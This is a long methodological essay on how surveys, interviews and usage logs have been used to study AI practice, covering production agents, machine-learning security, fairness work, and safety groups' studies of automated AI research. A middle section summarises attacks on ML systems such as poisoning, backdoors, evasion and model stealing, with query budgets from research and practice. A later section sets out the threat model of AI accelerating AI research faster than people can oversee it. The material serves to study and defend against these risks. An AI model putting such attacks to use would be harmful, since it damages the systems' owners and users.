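The 70% figure refers to prompting, which means steering a finished model with written instructions instead of training it further. Of the other six teams, five at least sometimes trained a model on examples, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

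In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of those who replied used human evaluation, but we can't tell from their answers how many relied on it most. The questionnaire asked people to select every method that gave them confidence in their system. About 52% selected a method in which a model checks the output, and many selected both kinds. Pan and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write in the study's summary that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation".

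The interviews partly make up for this, because every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had people review the results. The 31 respondents were also unusual in that they had finished the first part of the questionnaire and agreed to continue to the optional second part, which contained the question.

Reliability has a similar problem. Respondents ranked five broad categories by importance for further development, and 11 of 29 put "core technical performance" first. That category includes reliability, but also speed, growth in the number of users, and limits on computing power, so a respondent worried only about computing power would have ranked it first too.

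The evidence for reliability in particular comes mainly from the interviews, where several teams described, for example, tests that covered too little and mistakes that became more common as tasks grew more complicated. Together, the interviews and the ranking make a good case that reliability is a leading concern, but the 38% does not measure it.

### Sampling error and missing answers

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by chance. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

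margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If all 86 respondents had answered the question about steps, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 86) ≈ 0.099, or about 10 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 58% to 78% around the reported 68%. But only 60 people answered, so the margin is about 12 points and the range is roughly 56% to 80%.

Pan and colleagues estimated their own ranges by bootstrapping. A computer drew answers at random from those received, putting each one back before drawing the next, and then recalculated the share. The team repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the share varied. Bootstrapping needs fewer assumptions than the formula, but it can only reuse the answers received, which did not come from a random sample. Neither calculation can correct for people who never saw the questionnaire.

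Missing answers can affect a survey's results more than chance does. Among the 86 deployed systems, 26 respondents didn't answer the question about steps. If all of their agents took more than ten steps, the share taking ten or fewer would be 41 of 86, or 48%. If none did, it would be 67 of 86, or 78%. For human evaluation, 55 answers are missing, so the share could be anywhere from 27% to 91%. Neither extreme is likely, since people who skip a question are probably not all alike. Still, a reader who sees "86 systems" beside "74%" is unlikely to realize how much the result depends on the people who didn't answer.

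The team asks readers to treat its findings as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common something is. This is good advice, but it would have more effect next to the percentages in the summary. Small samples also weaken expert rankings such as the one by O'Brien and colleagues.

Repeating a survey can show whether something is changing. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *State of Production ML reports* cover the tools practitioners use to run machine-learning systems, how they organise the work and what they find difficult. The institute analysed 177 responses for its 2024 edition and 135 for 2025, and compared the answers to questions that appeared in both. It calculates each percentage from the people who answered that question, and warns that its respondents selected themselves, so the results describe only the people who responded.

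Survey results can differ between editions even when practice hasn't changed. With random samples of 177 and 135, a share near 50% would have to move by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The mix of respondents can also change from year to year. If more people from small companies answered in 2025, for example, a tool popular with them would appear to gain users even if nobody had switched to it. Following the same people over time would solve this, but many would drop out.

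### Who answers and how well they can

Researchers who recruit through personal contacts tend to get participants who resemble those contacts. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and 15 of the 20 belonged to late-stage or mature organisations.

One comparison within the study suggests that this mattered. Only three of the 20 interviewed teams built their agents with an outside framework, meaning ready-made software for connecting models and tools. In the questionnaire, 61% of deployed systems used one, though fewer than 30 people answered. Large companies can more easily afford to write their own software, so the two figures may describe different kinds of organisation. The researchers nevertheless used the interview figure for their finding that teams with agents in production favour custom software (17 of 20, or 85%). The disagreement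 deserved more attention, because a company that sells frameworks, or a researcher who wants to improve them, would draw opposite conclusions from the two figures.

Successful teams are also more likely to take part in a survey. Pan and colleagues looked for agents that had reached real users, which suited their subject but left them without failed agents for comparison. In a summary for general readers on the conference page for *Measuring Agents in Production*, they write that "the best agents are deliberately simple", but the data cannot support "best" without that comparison. If most abandoned agents had also stopped for a person within ten steps, the limit would not explain why the others survived.

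The full set of responses includes prototypes and research systems, which tended to run for more steps. But being a prototype doesn't mean a system failed, and the responses describe different systems at a single point in time, so they don't show that any team reduced its agent's freedom before release. Some of the interviewed developers did say that they limit that freedom on purpose.

Secrecy affects both who takes part and what they say. Some organisations' policies forbid interviews, and a company that has just had an embarrassing accident has more reason than most to refuse. Those that took part did so under confidentiality agreements, so the team left out names, merged similar cases in its list, and sometimes took notes instead of recording. Its questionnaire also required little technical detail or disclosure, so that more people could complete it. These concessions probably made the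 study possible, but outsiders can't check a claim with the company it came from.

People who are willing to talk still give inaccurate answers, because they misremember or want to present themselves well. Respondents had to estimate how many people use their agent on an average day and how long its instructions typically are. An engineer may describe the limit written in the design even though the running system sometimes exceeds it. In a survey like Serban's, where every item is a recommended practice, some people will say their team follows a practice because they feel the team should.

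Surveying agents is also difficult because the field has not agreed on what an "agent" is. Pan and colleagues began by asking people how many systems they contribute to that they would personally call agents, agentic or assistants. This wording avoided imposing a definition, but it also let in systems that another researcher would call ordinary software with a language model inside. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance.

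A study that counted only systems that plan their own work would exclude many of these, and the rest might well run for more than ten steps. The 68% figure therefore depends partly on what respondents call an agent. The narrower definition may be the relevant one for a safety group worried about systems that act with little supervision, and the group would need to ask the question again using that definition.

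### Questionnaires, interviews, papers and usage logs

Some of these problems become visible only when researchers study the same people with several methods. *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues, 2024) examines researchers who apply machine learning to software engineering. It draws on 195 research articles, 47 survey responses from authors, and interviews with 14 influential researchers in the field.

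The habits that the researchers commonly named as good practice included tuning a model's settings before the final training, checking data by hand, involving human experts in evaluation, and testing qualities other than accuracy. Each appeared in at most 39 of the articles (20%).

The articles alone might suggest that the field neglects these practices, even if the researchers' answers give the impression that everybody follows them. The gap could mean that researchers don't do what they recommend, that they do it but leave it out of the paper, or that the practice does not suit every project. Telling these explanations apart would require examining the code and data behind a sample of the articles, or asking the authors about each one.

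Published work can also over-represent whatever seems new, since few people would write a paper about a routine practice such as lecturing. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that the literature on teaching machine learning to software engineers deals almost entirely with hands-on methods, but the experts they interviewed said that ordinary courses and textbooks are common too.

Records of use, such as a company's logs, don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with its models through the public API. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, a change that few users could have reported accurately.

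The increase was smooth across new model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that greater ability is not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise.

This result can be consistent with the finding that most deployed agents take ten steps or fewer, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic measured the longest sessions in its own product in minutes, whereas Pan and colleagues asked about the number of steps in many organisations' products. An agent could take 45 minutes to complete ten steps. The studies also covered different mixes of work. The Decoder reports that software engineering made up close to half of the tool calls (occasions on which an agent used another program) in Anthropic's data, while only some of the deployed agents in the other study write code.

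Logs also don't show the reasons behind a practice. Suppose one company forbids its agents to change live systems and another has never needed them to. Neither set of logs would contain such changes, but only the first company has a safeguard. An interviewer could quickly learn this by asking.

Logs also offer large samples. In a later analysis, Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, dating from October 2025 to April 2026. For a share near 50%, the sampling error on that many random sessions would be under 0.2 percentage points. But the sessions average only 1.7 per person over seven months, and Anthropic puts average use of the tool at 20 hours a week, so they must be a small sample of what those people did. They also contain nothing about people who use a competitor's agent, so the small margin of error applies only to Anthropic's customers.

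The period a survey covers can also be narrow. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report on how people use its models drew on conversations from 5 to 12 February. This sample can describe ordinary work in that week, but it would misrepresent jobs with busy seasons, such as preparing tax returns.

Researchers also have to sort the logs into categories, as they do with free text in a questionnaire. For the January report in the same series, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations, including how much autonomy Claude had and how successful it was. A model can sort far more material than three human labellers, but here it was judging its own maker's product. It could also miss mistakes in an answer that a person found useful at the time, if the person discovered them only after the conversation ended.

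Anthropic (2026) acknowledged part of this problem in its June report, explaining that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside people's sessions. It had therefore launched a survey in April asking users how they think AI is changing their work and what they want from it. Pan and colleagues, who started with interviews and a questionnaire, are now trying to audit deployed systems directly. If they get access to enough systems, they could check whether agents actually run under the limits their developers describe.

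## Where surveys of practice contradicted research assumptions

A survey can contradict researchers' assumptions only if someone knows what those assumptions are. They are easier to identify in security research than in most fields, because an experiment on an attack has to give the attacker some access to the system. Readers can infer the assumption from the set-up and then ask practitioners whether outsiders really have that access.

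### Attacks on machine-learning systems

Research on machine-learning security has concentrated on six kinds of attack:

- poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the model performs worse
- backdoors, which are patterns planted during training that later trigger a particular wrong answer
- evasion, which means changing an input so that a finished model misjudges it
- model stealing, which means copying a model's behaviour without the owner's consent
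- membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data
- attribute inference, which means learning some sensitive property of the training data from the model

Researchers had shown in experiments that attacks on machine learning can work, but they knew little about how often anyone used them against a real company. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself, three involving evasion and two involving poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

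The most detailed case needed no technical skill. A partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Of the other 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify.

Practitioners' worries followed a similar pattern. When the team asked practitioners an open question about their most pressing security challenges, they mentioned attacks on machine learning 21 times and conventional security problems, such as access control, 35 times. They mentioned data most, 52 times, often in terms as vague as "data security".

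The low number of reported attacks could mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them. For example, an engineer may see nothing to report when somebody copies a model by sending it ordinary-looking requests. Asking people which attacks worry them can also mislead. The team asked about an invented threat in which altered training data deletes the model, and some respondents reported high concern, although they rated it clearly lower than the real attacks overall.

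In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked practitioners about outsiders' access to their AI systems rather than about their worries. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in an anonymous questionnaire about one of their AI projects, although 70 left some questions blank. They reported whether outsiders could reach the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs or obtain the model itself. The team then compared the answers with the access attackers have in research papers, which it took from published reviews of each kind of attack.

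All six attacks were relevant, because some respondents gave outsiders the access each one needs. About 35% of respondents allowed enough access for model stealing, and about the same share allowed enough for evasion by an attacker who cannot see inside the model. Only 4.1% allowed enough for evasion by an attacker who can see inside it. These figures don't show that an attack would succeed, since an attacker needs more than access.

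The clearest mismatch was in the number of queries (inputs) that an outsider can send to the model. Some attacks send many queries and learn from the answers, so limiting queries also limits these attacks. The table compares the number of queries that the attack in each research paper needed with the number that practitioners said they allowed.

| Queries | Model-stealing papers | Evasion papers | Practitioners |
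|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 5 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

In 25 of the 40 model-stealing papers, the attacks needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of practitioners set a limit in that range. In practice, access was mostly either unlimited or not given at all. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have studied the query limits practitioners report least often, and recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

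The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no query limit. In total, 24.1% of practitioners (7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6%) allow at least 1,000 queries and 44.4% allow at least some queries, so such an attack has enough access to a little over half the systems that accept queries. Grosse and colleagues make a similar calculation for attacks that need at least 100 queries. Their recommendation still makes sense, since attacks that need fewer queries could reach more systems and a company with no limit can easily add one.

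Research also assumed that attackers had more access to training data than practitioners reported. In one review of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the data in 13 papers and more than that in the other three. Among the practitioners, 71.6% said that outsiders could not reach their final training data. An attacker might still tamper with some of that data's public sources, but 30.3% of respondents used no public data, and another 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. The share of public data probably overstates how much an attacker could alter, because if a team takes 40% of its data from the web, no one person controls all of that 40%.

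Several research assumptions matched practice. Almost half the respondents (48.1%) took a model from outside and trained it further on their own data, and 12 of 32 backdoor papers had studied this setup. Many companies' datasets were also about as small as those academics have used for years. However, companies often had a great many examples with only a few measurements for each, and researchers have rarely studied how that combination affects security.

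Respondents who knew more about AI security did not run noticeably less accessible systems, which makes it harder to treat current access as a safeguard. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models, applications or industries may explain the differences in access instead. If so, access could change whenever a company launches a new product, without anyone making a decision about security.

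The survey also covers only the access that practitioners know about. No respondent would have listed the access an attacker gains when an employee leaks data, so research may overstate attackers' access by less than the survey implies. The team finished recruiting in 2023 and did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the query limits in particular may be a poor guide to today's products built on language models.

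Some security researchers have since become more careful about the access they assume attackers have. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying models that classify images. Few of the papers stated a threat model, and some that stated one never tested it, so the team had to reconstruct most of the assumptions from the experiments. They found that only a small fraction of the attacks could fairly be compared with each other. Their guidance for future work takes account of what the attacker knows, what the target system reveals and how many queries the attacker sends, and they use survey figures to judge how many queries are practical.

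This is close to what the 2023 survey recommended. But Kathrin Grosse is an author of both papers, and the survey took its figures on model-stealing research from an earlier review by Oliynyk and others. The guidance is therefore good evidence that these researchers changed how they think attacks should be evaluated, but much weaker evidence that the field did.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) is a less obvious example. It groups model-stealing results by number of queries and tests attackers who don't have the victim's original data, even at the lowest query counts, where all earlier attacks had relied on that data. This gives attackers less to work with, but the lowest group covers anything under 2,500 queries, and Grosse and colleagues wanted researchers to aim for a limit of 100.

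Work on language models has begun to count queries too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) deals with attackers who train their own model on the answers of someone else's. Its threat model specifies the total number of queries, the number of different prompts available to the attacker, and what the service lets the attacker see. Computation on the attacker's own machines doesn't count towards the limits. The stated reason is that a provider controls access to its service but not the attacker's computers. This argument rests on how such services work rather than on a survey.

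*FRAME* (2025) turns the idea into a practical method for assessing the risk of attacks on a particular system. Its questions, worded to suit the product, include how easily an attacker could collect data similar to the training data and how much the attacker knows about the model's design. A company that answers them for its own system has less need for an industry average.

These changes fit the survey's recommendations, but security specialists have their own reasons to think about access and might have done the same work without the survey. The changes are also confined to papers and tools, and they don't show that any funder redirected money.

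### Fairness in commercial products

Fairness researchers had made assumptions about developers. By 2019 they had written a great deal about statistical definitions of fairness and about algorithms that "de-bias" a model, or reduce unwanted differences in how it treats groups of people. Most of this work treated the training data as fixed. Methods for checking a model also usually assumed that the developer knew sensitive facts about each individual, such as gender or race.

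In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied whether commercial teams worked under these conditions. They first interviewed six product managers for half an hour each to get a general sense of the problems. They then interviewed 29 practitioners from 19 teams, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about every stage from collecting data to fixing a fairness problem in a finished product.

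One question in the second round was designed to get interviewees to think beyond the tools they already had. They recalled a difficult episode and imagined returning to it with an oracle that could answer any question. The interviewer then asked how their team currently tried to answer the questions they would ask the oracle, which often led interviewees to notice gaps in their own practice.

The team wrote a questionnaire to find out how common the problems were, basing the answer options on the interviews, and analysed responses from 267 practitioners. Many questions went only to people whose earlier answers made them relevant.

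Most interviewees said their teams looked to the training data more than the model when trying to improve fairness. The questionnaire supported this. Only 21% of respondents, or about 56 people, worked on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem, but the most common remedy, used by 73% of those teams, was collecting more training data. An algorithm that takes the data as fixed leaves out this remedy.

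Collecting the right data was difficult. An engineer working on automatic essay scoring said the model needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were very rare in the data. The team wanted a way to find such essays without paying people to score every essay. Teams disagreed about whether to start by collecting more data. A developer on an image captioning team called it a last resort because of the cost, while a product manager on another captioning team said they usually started there.

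Practitioners also needed help discovering problems. Several interviewees' teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, but they could only think of harms they knew something about. In one case, customers complained that a system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures, but nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like.

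Teams often learned about serious problems from customers or the press, whereas they looked for security risks in advance. Of the respondents who answered a question about fairness problems, 49% said their team had found possible ones in its products. Of the rest, 80% suspected there might be some they had missed.

The assumption that teams have demographic data about individuals was often wrong. Many teams had data on race or gender only for a region or a school, or not at all, and US schools typically forbid companies to collect it for each pupil. One team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it. Of the respondents asked, 70% said that a way to check fairness without individual-level data would be at least very useful.

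Developers solved some problems without changing the data or the algorithm. An image-captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so its developers replaced both words with "healthcare professional". Researchers who measure only the model's accuracy for men and women would probably not have thought of this fix.

Practitioners still cared about algorithms, and researchers were already working on some of what they wanted. For example, 68% rated tools for simulating counterfactuals as at least very useful. Such a tool might rewrite an essay in another group's style to test whether the score changes. Interviewees had also searched the fairness literature for measures they could use, but often found none that suited their product.

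However, the questionnaire is a poor guide to which need should come first. It asked about many kinds of support, and between 52% and 71% of those asked said each one with a published figure would be very or extremely useful. Respondents did not have to choose between the tools, pay for them or find time to learn them. Some of the groups were also small, with about 30 people making up the 54% who wanted help comparing ways to fix a problem.

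The sample probably overstates the demand as well. Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had already attracted press coverage for bias, then asked their contacts to suggest others. They warn that they may have reached unusually motivated people. Many people refused to take part because they feared leaks to the press or distrusted researchers. Even among questionnaire respondents, only 21% said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none. A better tool may do little for a team whose managers don't care about fairness.

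Later work responded to the wish for methods that fit how companies develop products. In summer 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The researchers introduced two methods from safety engineering and asked how practitioners might use them.

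Failure mode and effects analysis breaks a system or process into parts, lists how each part could fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detection. System-theoretic process analysis maps the whole system, including the people in it, and looks for dangerous actions or missing feedback. People who built chatbots and search engines had told Holstein and colleagues that they thought fairness depended on how the whole product behaved. The second method comes closer to what they said they needed.

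The practitioners thought both methods could give their risk assessments useful structure, but saw difficulties in fitting the methods into a fast-moving industry. The study gathered first impressions, so it doesn't show that either method made a product fairer. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which Martelaro and others concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

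At least one need from the 2019 survey seems to have lasted. Holstein's team called for resources suited to particular applications, and the 2026 review of 161 studies of responsible AI practice still found too few tools suited to particular products and industries. This doesn't prove that researchers ignored the survey, because they may have worked on the problem without solving it, or produced tools that companies never adopted. Finding out whether fairness research as a whole has moved from algorithms to data would require comparing the subjects of papers from before and after 2019.

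### Products built around a model

Machine-learning researchers spent decades improving models and have only recently begun to study the software products that contain them. Research on testing has also focused more on the model and its data than on the system around them. Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, combined 50 studies of people who had to make the whole product work.

They used a meta-summary, a method that counts how often separate studies report the same finding. They found 341 papers published from 2010 to 2022, of which 39 met their criteria, and added 11 more from the reference lists of relevant papers. From these 50 papers they extracted 520 passages in which practitioners described a challenge. They put each passage on a virtual card and sorted the cards into groups, splitting and merging the groups until everyone involved was satisfied. They then counted how many studies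 contributed to each group.

| Challenge | Studies out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Too little infrastructure and tool support for developing models | 19 |
| Testing and debugging models that have no clear specification | 19 |
| Unrealistic expectations among customers, managers and colleagues | 17 |
| Turning business goals into measures of a model's performance | 17 |
| Checking and improving the quality of data | 17 |
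| Leaving plans for monitoring and change until after launch | 15 |
| Missing skills in the development team | 12 |
| No standard way to assess fairness, security or safety | 9 |

Several of these problems have nothing to do with model design. For example, some customers demanded a system that never raised a false alarm, or would pay for programming but not for improving the model afterwards.

The counts refer to studies, not people. A study with ten interviews counts as much as a questionnaire with 500 replies, so "19 of 50" doesn't mean that 38% of practitioners have the problem. It also doesn't mean that the other 31 studies found no such problem. Their researchers may never have asked about it, and Nahar and colleagues explicitly decline to count a study as disagreeing because it doesn't mention a problem. Most of the studies were also designed to find challenges, so they are unlikely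 to report that something is going well.

The total of 4,758 may also differ from the number of people who took part. It combines 947 interviews with 3,811 questionnaire responses from 43 of the studies. The other seven gave no numbers, so the true number could be higher, but it could also be lower because, as the team acknowledges, some practitioners may have taken part in several studies. Such overlap is more of a problem if it isn't random, and researchers tend to recruit through their own contacts. An engineer who is willing to talk and knows several academics could describe the same frustrating project three times, making it look like a widespread problem.

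This could happen because some of the 50 studies share an author. Jan Bosch is an author of four, and Alex Serban is the first author of three. A rough check is to count papers that share an author as one source. The 19 studies that report difficulty with testing and debugging include four such pairs, so they would count as 15 sources. That is still a lot of agreement, and the finding probably holds. However, the check would miss cases where two unrelated teams interviewed the same person, and it might wrongly merge two studies by one author that drew on different people.

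Readers can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. The meta-summary's 50 studies include the interviews and questionnaire by Holstein and colleagues and the interviews by Rismani and colleagues. Holstein's study is the meta-summary's only source for the claim that practitioners wait for customers to complain about unfairness, so someone who cited both the meta-summary and Holstein's study for that claim would have only one source.

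The meta-summary partly supports researchers' existing priorities on testing. Difficulty with testing models appears in 19 studies, difficulty with testing the interactions between models or the whole system in eight, and difficulty with testing and monitoring models in production in five. Nahar and colleagues had expected more concern about the wider system. They suggest that practitioners may not find testing it difficult, or that most organisations have not got far enough to try. If organisations haven't tried, a survey of current complaints would rank the problem too low.

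The team also believed that practice had settled and that new studies of challenges were close to repeating what people already knew. But its search ended in 2022, just before language models changed how many companies build AI products. Most of the teams interviewed in the production-agent study use a ready-made model with written instructions. A lack of tools for training models should therefore trouble them less, though they still find testing difficult.

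Nahar and colleagues hoped that their list would help researchers decide what to work on. Citations are poor evidence that it did, because researchers who have already decided to build a testing tool can cite the list to show that practitioners want one. It would be stronger evidence if a research group dropped a planned project, or a funder opened a new programme, and gave the list as the reason. Whether either has happened is an open question.

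## How safety researchers have studied the work of AI researchers

Safety groups study practice in at least one area, the work of AI researchers. They worry that AI systems could take over the research that produces better AI systems. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, notes that in some economic models, progress that would take many years at the current rate would instead take months. People would then have much less time to understand each new system before the next one arrived.

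Nobody can judge this threat model without knowing how researchers spend their days. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

An AI that instantly did the tasks that fill 60% of a researcher's working week would make the researcher 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. If those tasks filled only 5% of the week, the researcher would be 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times as fast. Testing the AI alone can't distinguish these cases, because they differ only in how the researcher's time is divided among tasks.

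### Epoch's interviews

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) studied what AI researchers' work consists of. He worked for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Several groups were already building tests of AI's research abilities, but Owen observed that they were picking tasks that "intuitively seem relevant", which is roughly what the critics complain about. AISI, a government safety body, funded the study to try to improve on this. According to its *Cross-post* about the study, AISI wanted to explore researchers' differing predictions and their suggestions for evaluating the relevant abilities.

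Owen found participants through their publications, professional contacts and referrals. Of the eight, four had experience developing large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects, and two were graduate students. He asked them about their daily work, their forecasts and the design of tests, so the interviews mix evidence about practice with expert opinion.

Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that they set aside little time for either. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One estimated that debugging takes up about 70% of coding time, counting all the time after the code first fails.

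Some of the work hardly appears in research papers. One participant dealt with problems in large computing clusters, and another painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned such work. Someone designing a test from published papers could easily leave this work out, and Owen notes that existing benchmarks cover it less well than other tasks.

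Participants' forecasts for the next five years varied widely. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected help mainly with routine work. All the participants thought AI would take over coding and debugging before it took over forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

Owen also showed participants two tasks from tests already in development. In one, an agent has to replace part of a language model with sparse attention, which needs less computation, then train the model further and measure the result. In the other, it has to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Five participants predicted that an agent able to do work like the first task would significantly accelerate AI research, and six predicted this for the second.

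Their estimates for the first task depended heavily on their jobs. One participant said that such an agent would automate 60% of their time, while another expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The first had spent at least a month implementing types of sparse attention, so the task happened to resemble their own work. With only eight participants, one such coincidence can noticeably change the overall impression.

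Participants also said the two tasks lacked errors that produce wrong results without warning, supervision of long training runs, and dataset preparation. When Owen asked how they would detect the automation of AI research, five of the eight suggested measuring how much AI tools help human researchers. Another idea was to track how researchers use their time before deciding what to test, and Owen proposed using screen recordings for this.

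### What the interviews did and didn't determine

In November 2024, three months after Owen's report, METR released RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. The best agents at the time scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had a total of 32 hours. Agents have improved greatly since then.

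Given the timing, the interviews probably didn't determine the tasks in RE-Bench, but they help with interpreting the scores. The tasks resemble the engineering that all eight participants found time-consuming. However, a task lasting a few hours can't include planning a months-long project, and it leaves out most of the work of keeping a large cluster running. A high score would therefore be more relevant to some researchers' jobs than to others.

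Epoch AI later produced a taxonomy of more than sixty tasks in AI research and development. Its six categories cover deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. They are quite similar to the areas of work Owen's participants described, but Epoch says it based the taxonomy on a literature review and brainstorming. Epoch's staff also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5, and called the result a first attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic have since used Epoch's work to measure automation in-house, so any task Epoch overlooked could be missing from their figures too.

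The interviews provided a description of the work and a list of things the tests omitted. The threat model came from arguments about economic growth, and the tests came largely from their builders' judgement. Safety groups did study practice here, but they studied AI researchers because faster AI research is the danger they have in mind. They have no similar reason to find out what people at a hospital or a small software firm find difficult.

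### METR's trial with software developers

METR measured productivity directly, as most of Owen's participants had wanted, but it recruited open-source programmers instead of AI researchers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task, so developers couldn't save AI for the tasks it suited best.

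The developers predicted the effect of AI before they started and estimated it again after the study. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | 19% more | 119 minutes |

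Developers reported that AI had reduced the time their work took by 20%, but the work had taken longer with AI. The confidence interval for the increase was 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been small. Even a 2% increase, though, is far from the reduction they reported.

This is a serious problem for questionnaires about productivity. An engineer can remember what she used an AI tool for, but she has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. If most engineers in a survey say AI saves them time, that is good evidence that they believe it, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Questions about which tools people use or which checks they run don't depend on this kind of guess, so the trial doesn't discredit surveys of practice in general.

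METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time the returning developers took by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

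For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. If AI cuts eight of them to 18 hours each and the other two to two hours each, the total falls from 200 hours to 148, a saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving would be 10%.

Other problems arose after the tasks had been assigned. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Some developers produced work of a different quality when they used AI. Some did something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long the task had taken.

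METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, based partly on conversations with them. It acknowledges that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. Their reluctance to work without AI is better evidence in one respect, because they gave up paid work to avoid doing so. But that reluctance doesn't measure speed either. One developer who hesitated to take part explained, "I really like using AI!", and others may also find the work more pleasant with it.

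METR could repair the trial by setting the tasks itself, but the developers would then no longer be doing the work they would normally choose. It could instead allow each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of them might refuse to take part, and the effect would be harder to detect. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It still hopes to learn something useful from questionnaires by choosing the questions carefully and combining them with studies of how people use their time.

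### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

AI companies can see much more of their own researchers' work than an outside group can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, claims that the company had, by its own measurements, built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

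By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, with eight hours of running time counted as one agent-workday. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked. The measure includes all of an agent's running time, whether or not the agent succeeds at its task. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who maintain its infrastructure.

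OpenAI used Epoch's taxonomy to sort the output of its coding agents. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output. This fits the prediction by Owen's participants that AI would take over implementation before it took over choosing what to study.

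OpenAI used another AI system to classify whether the agents had succeeded at their tasks. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which might well have a different success rate. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

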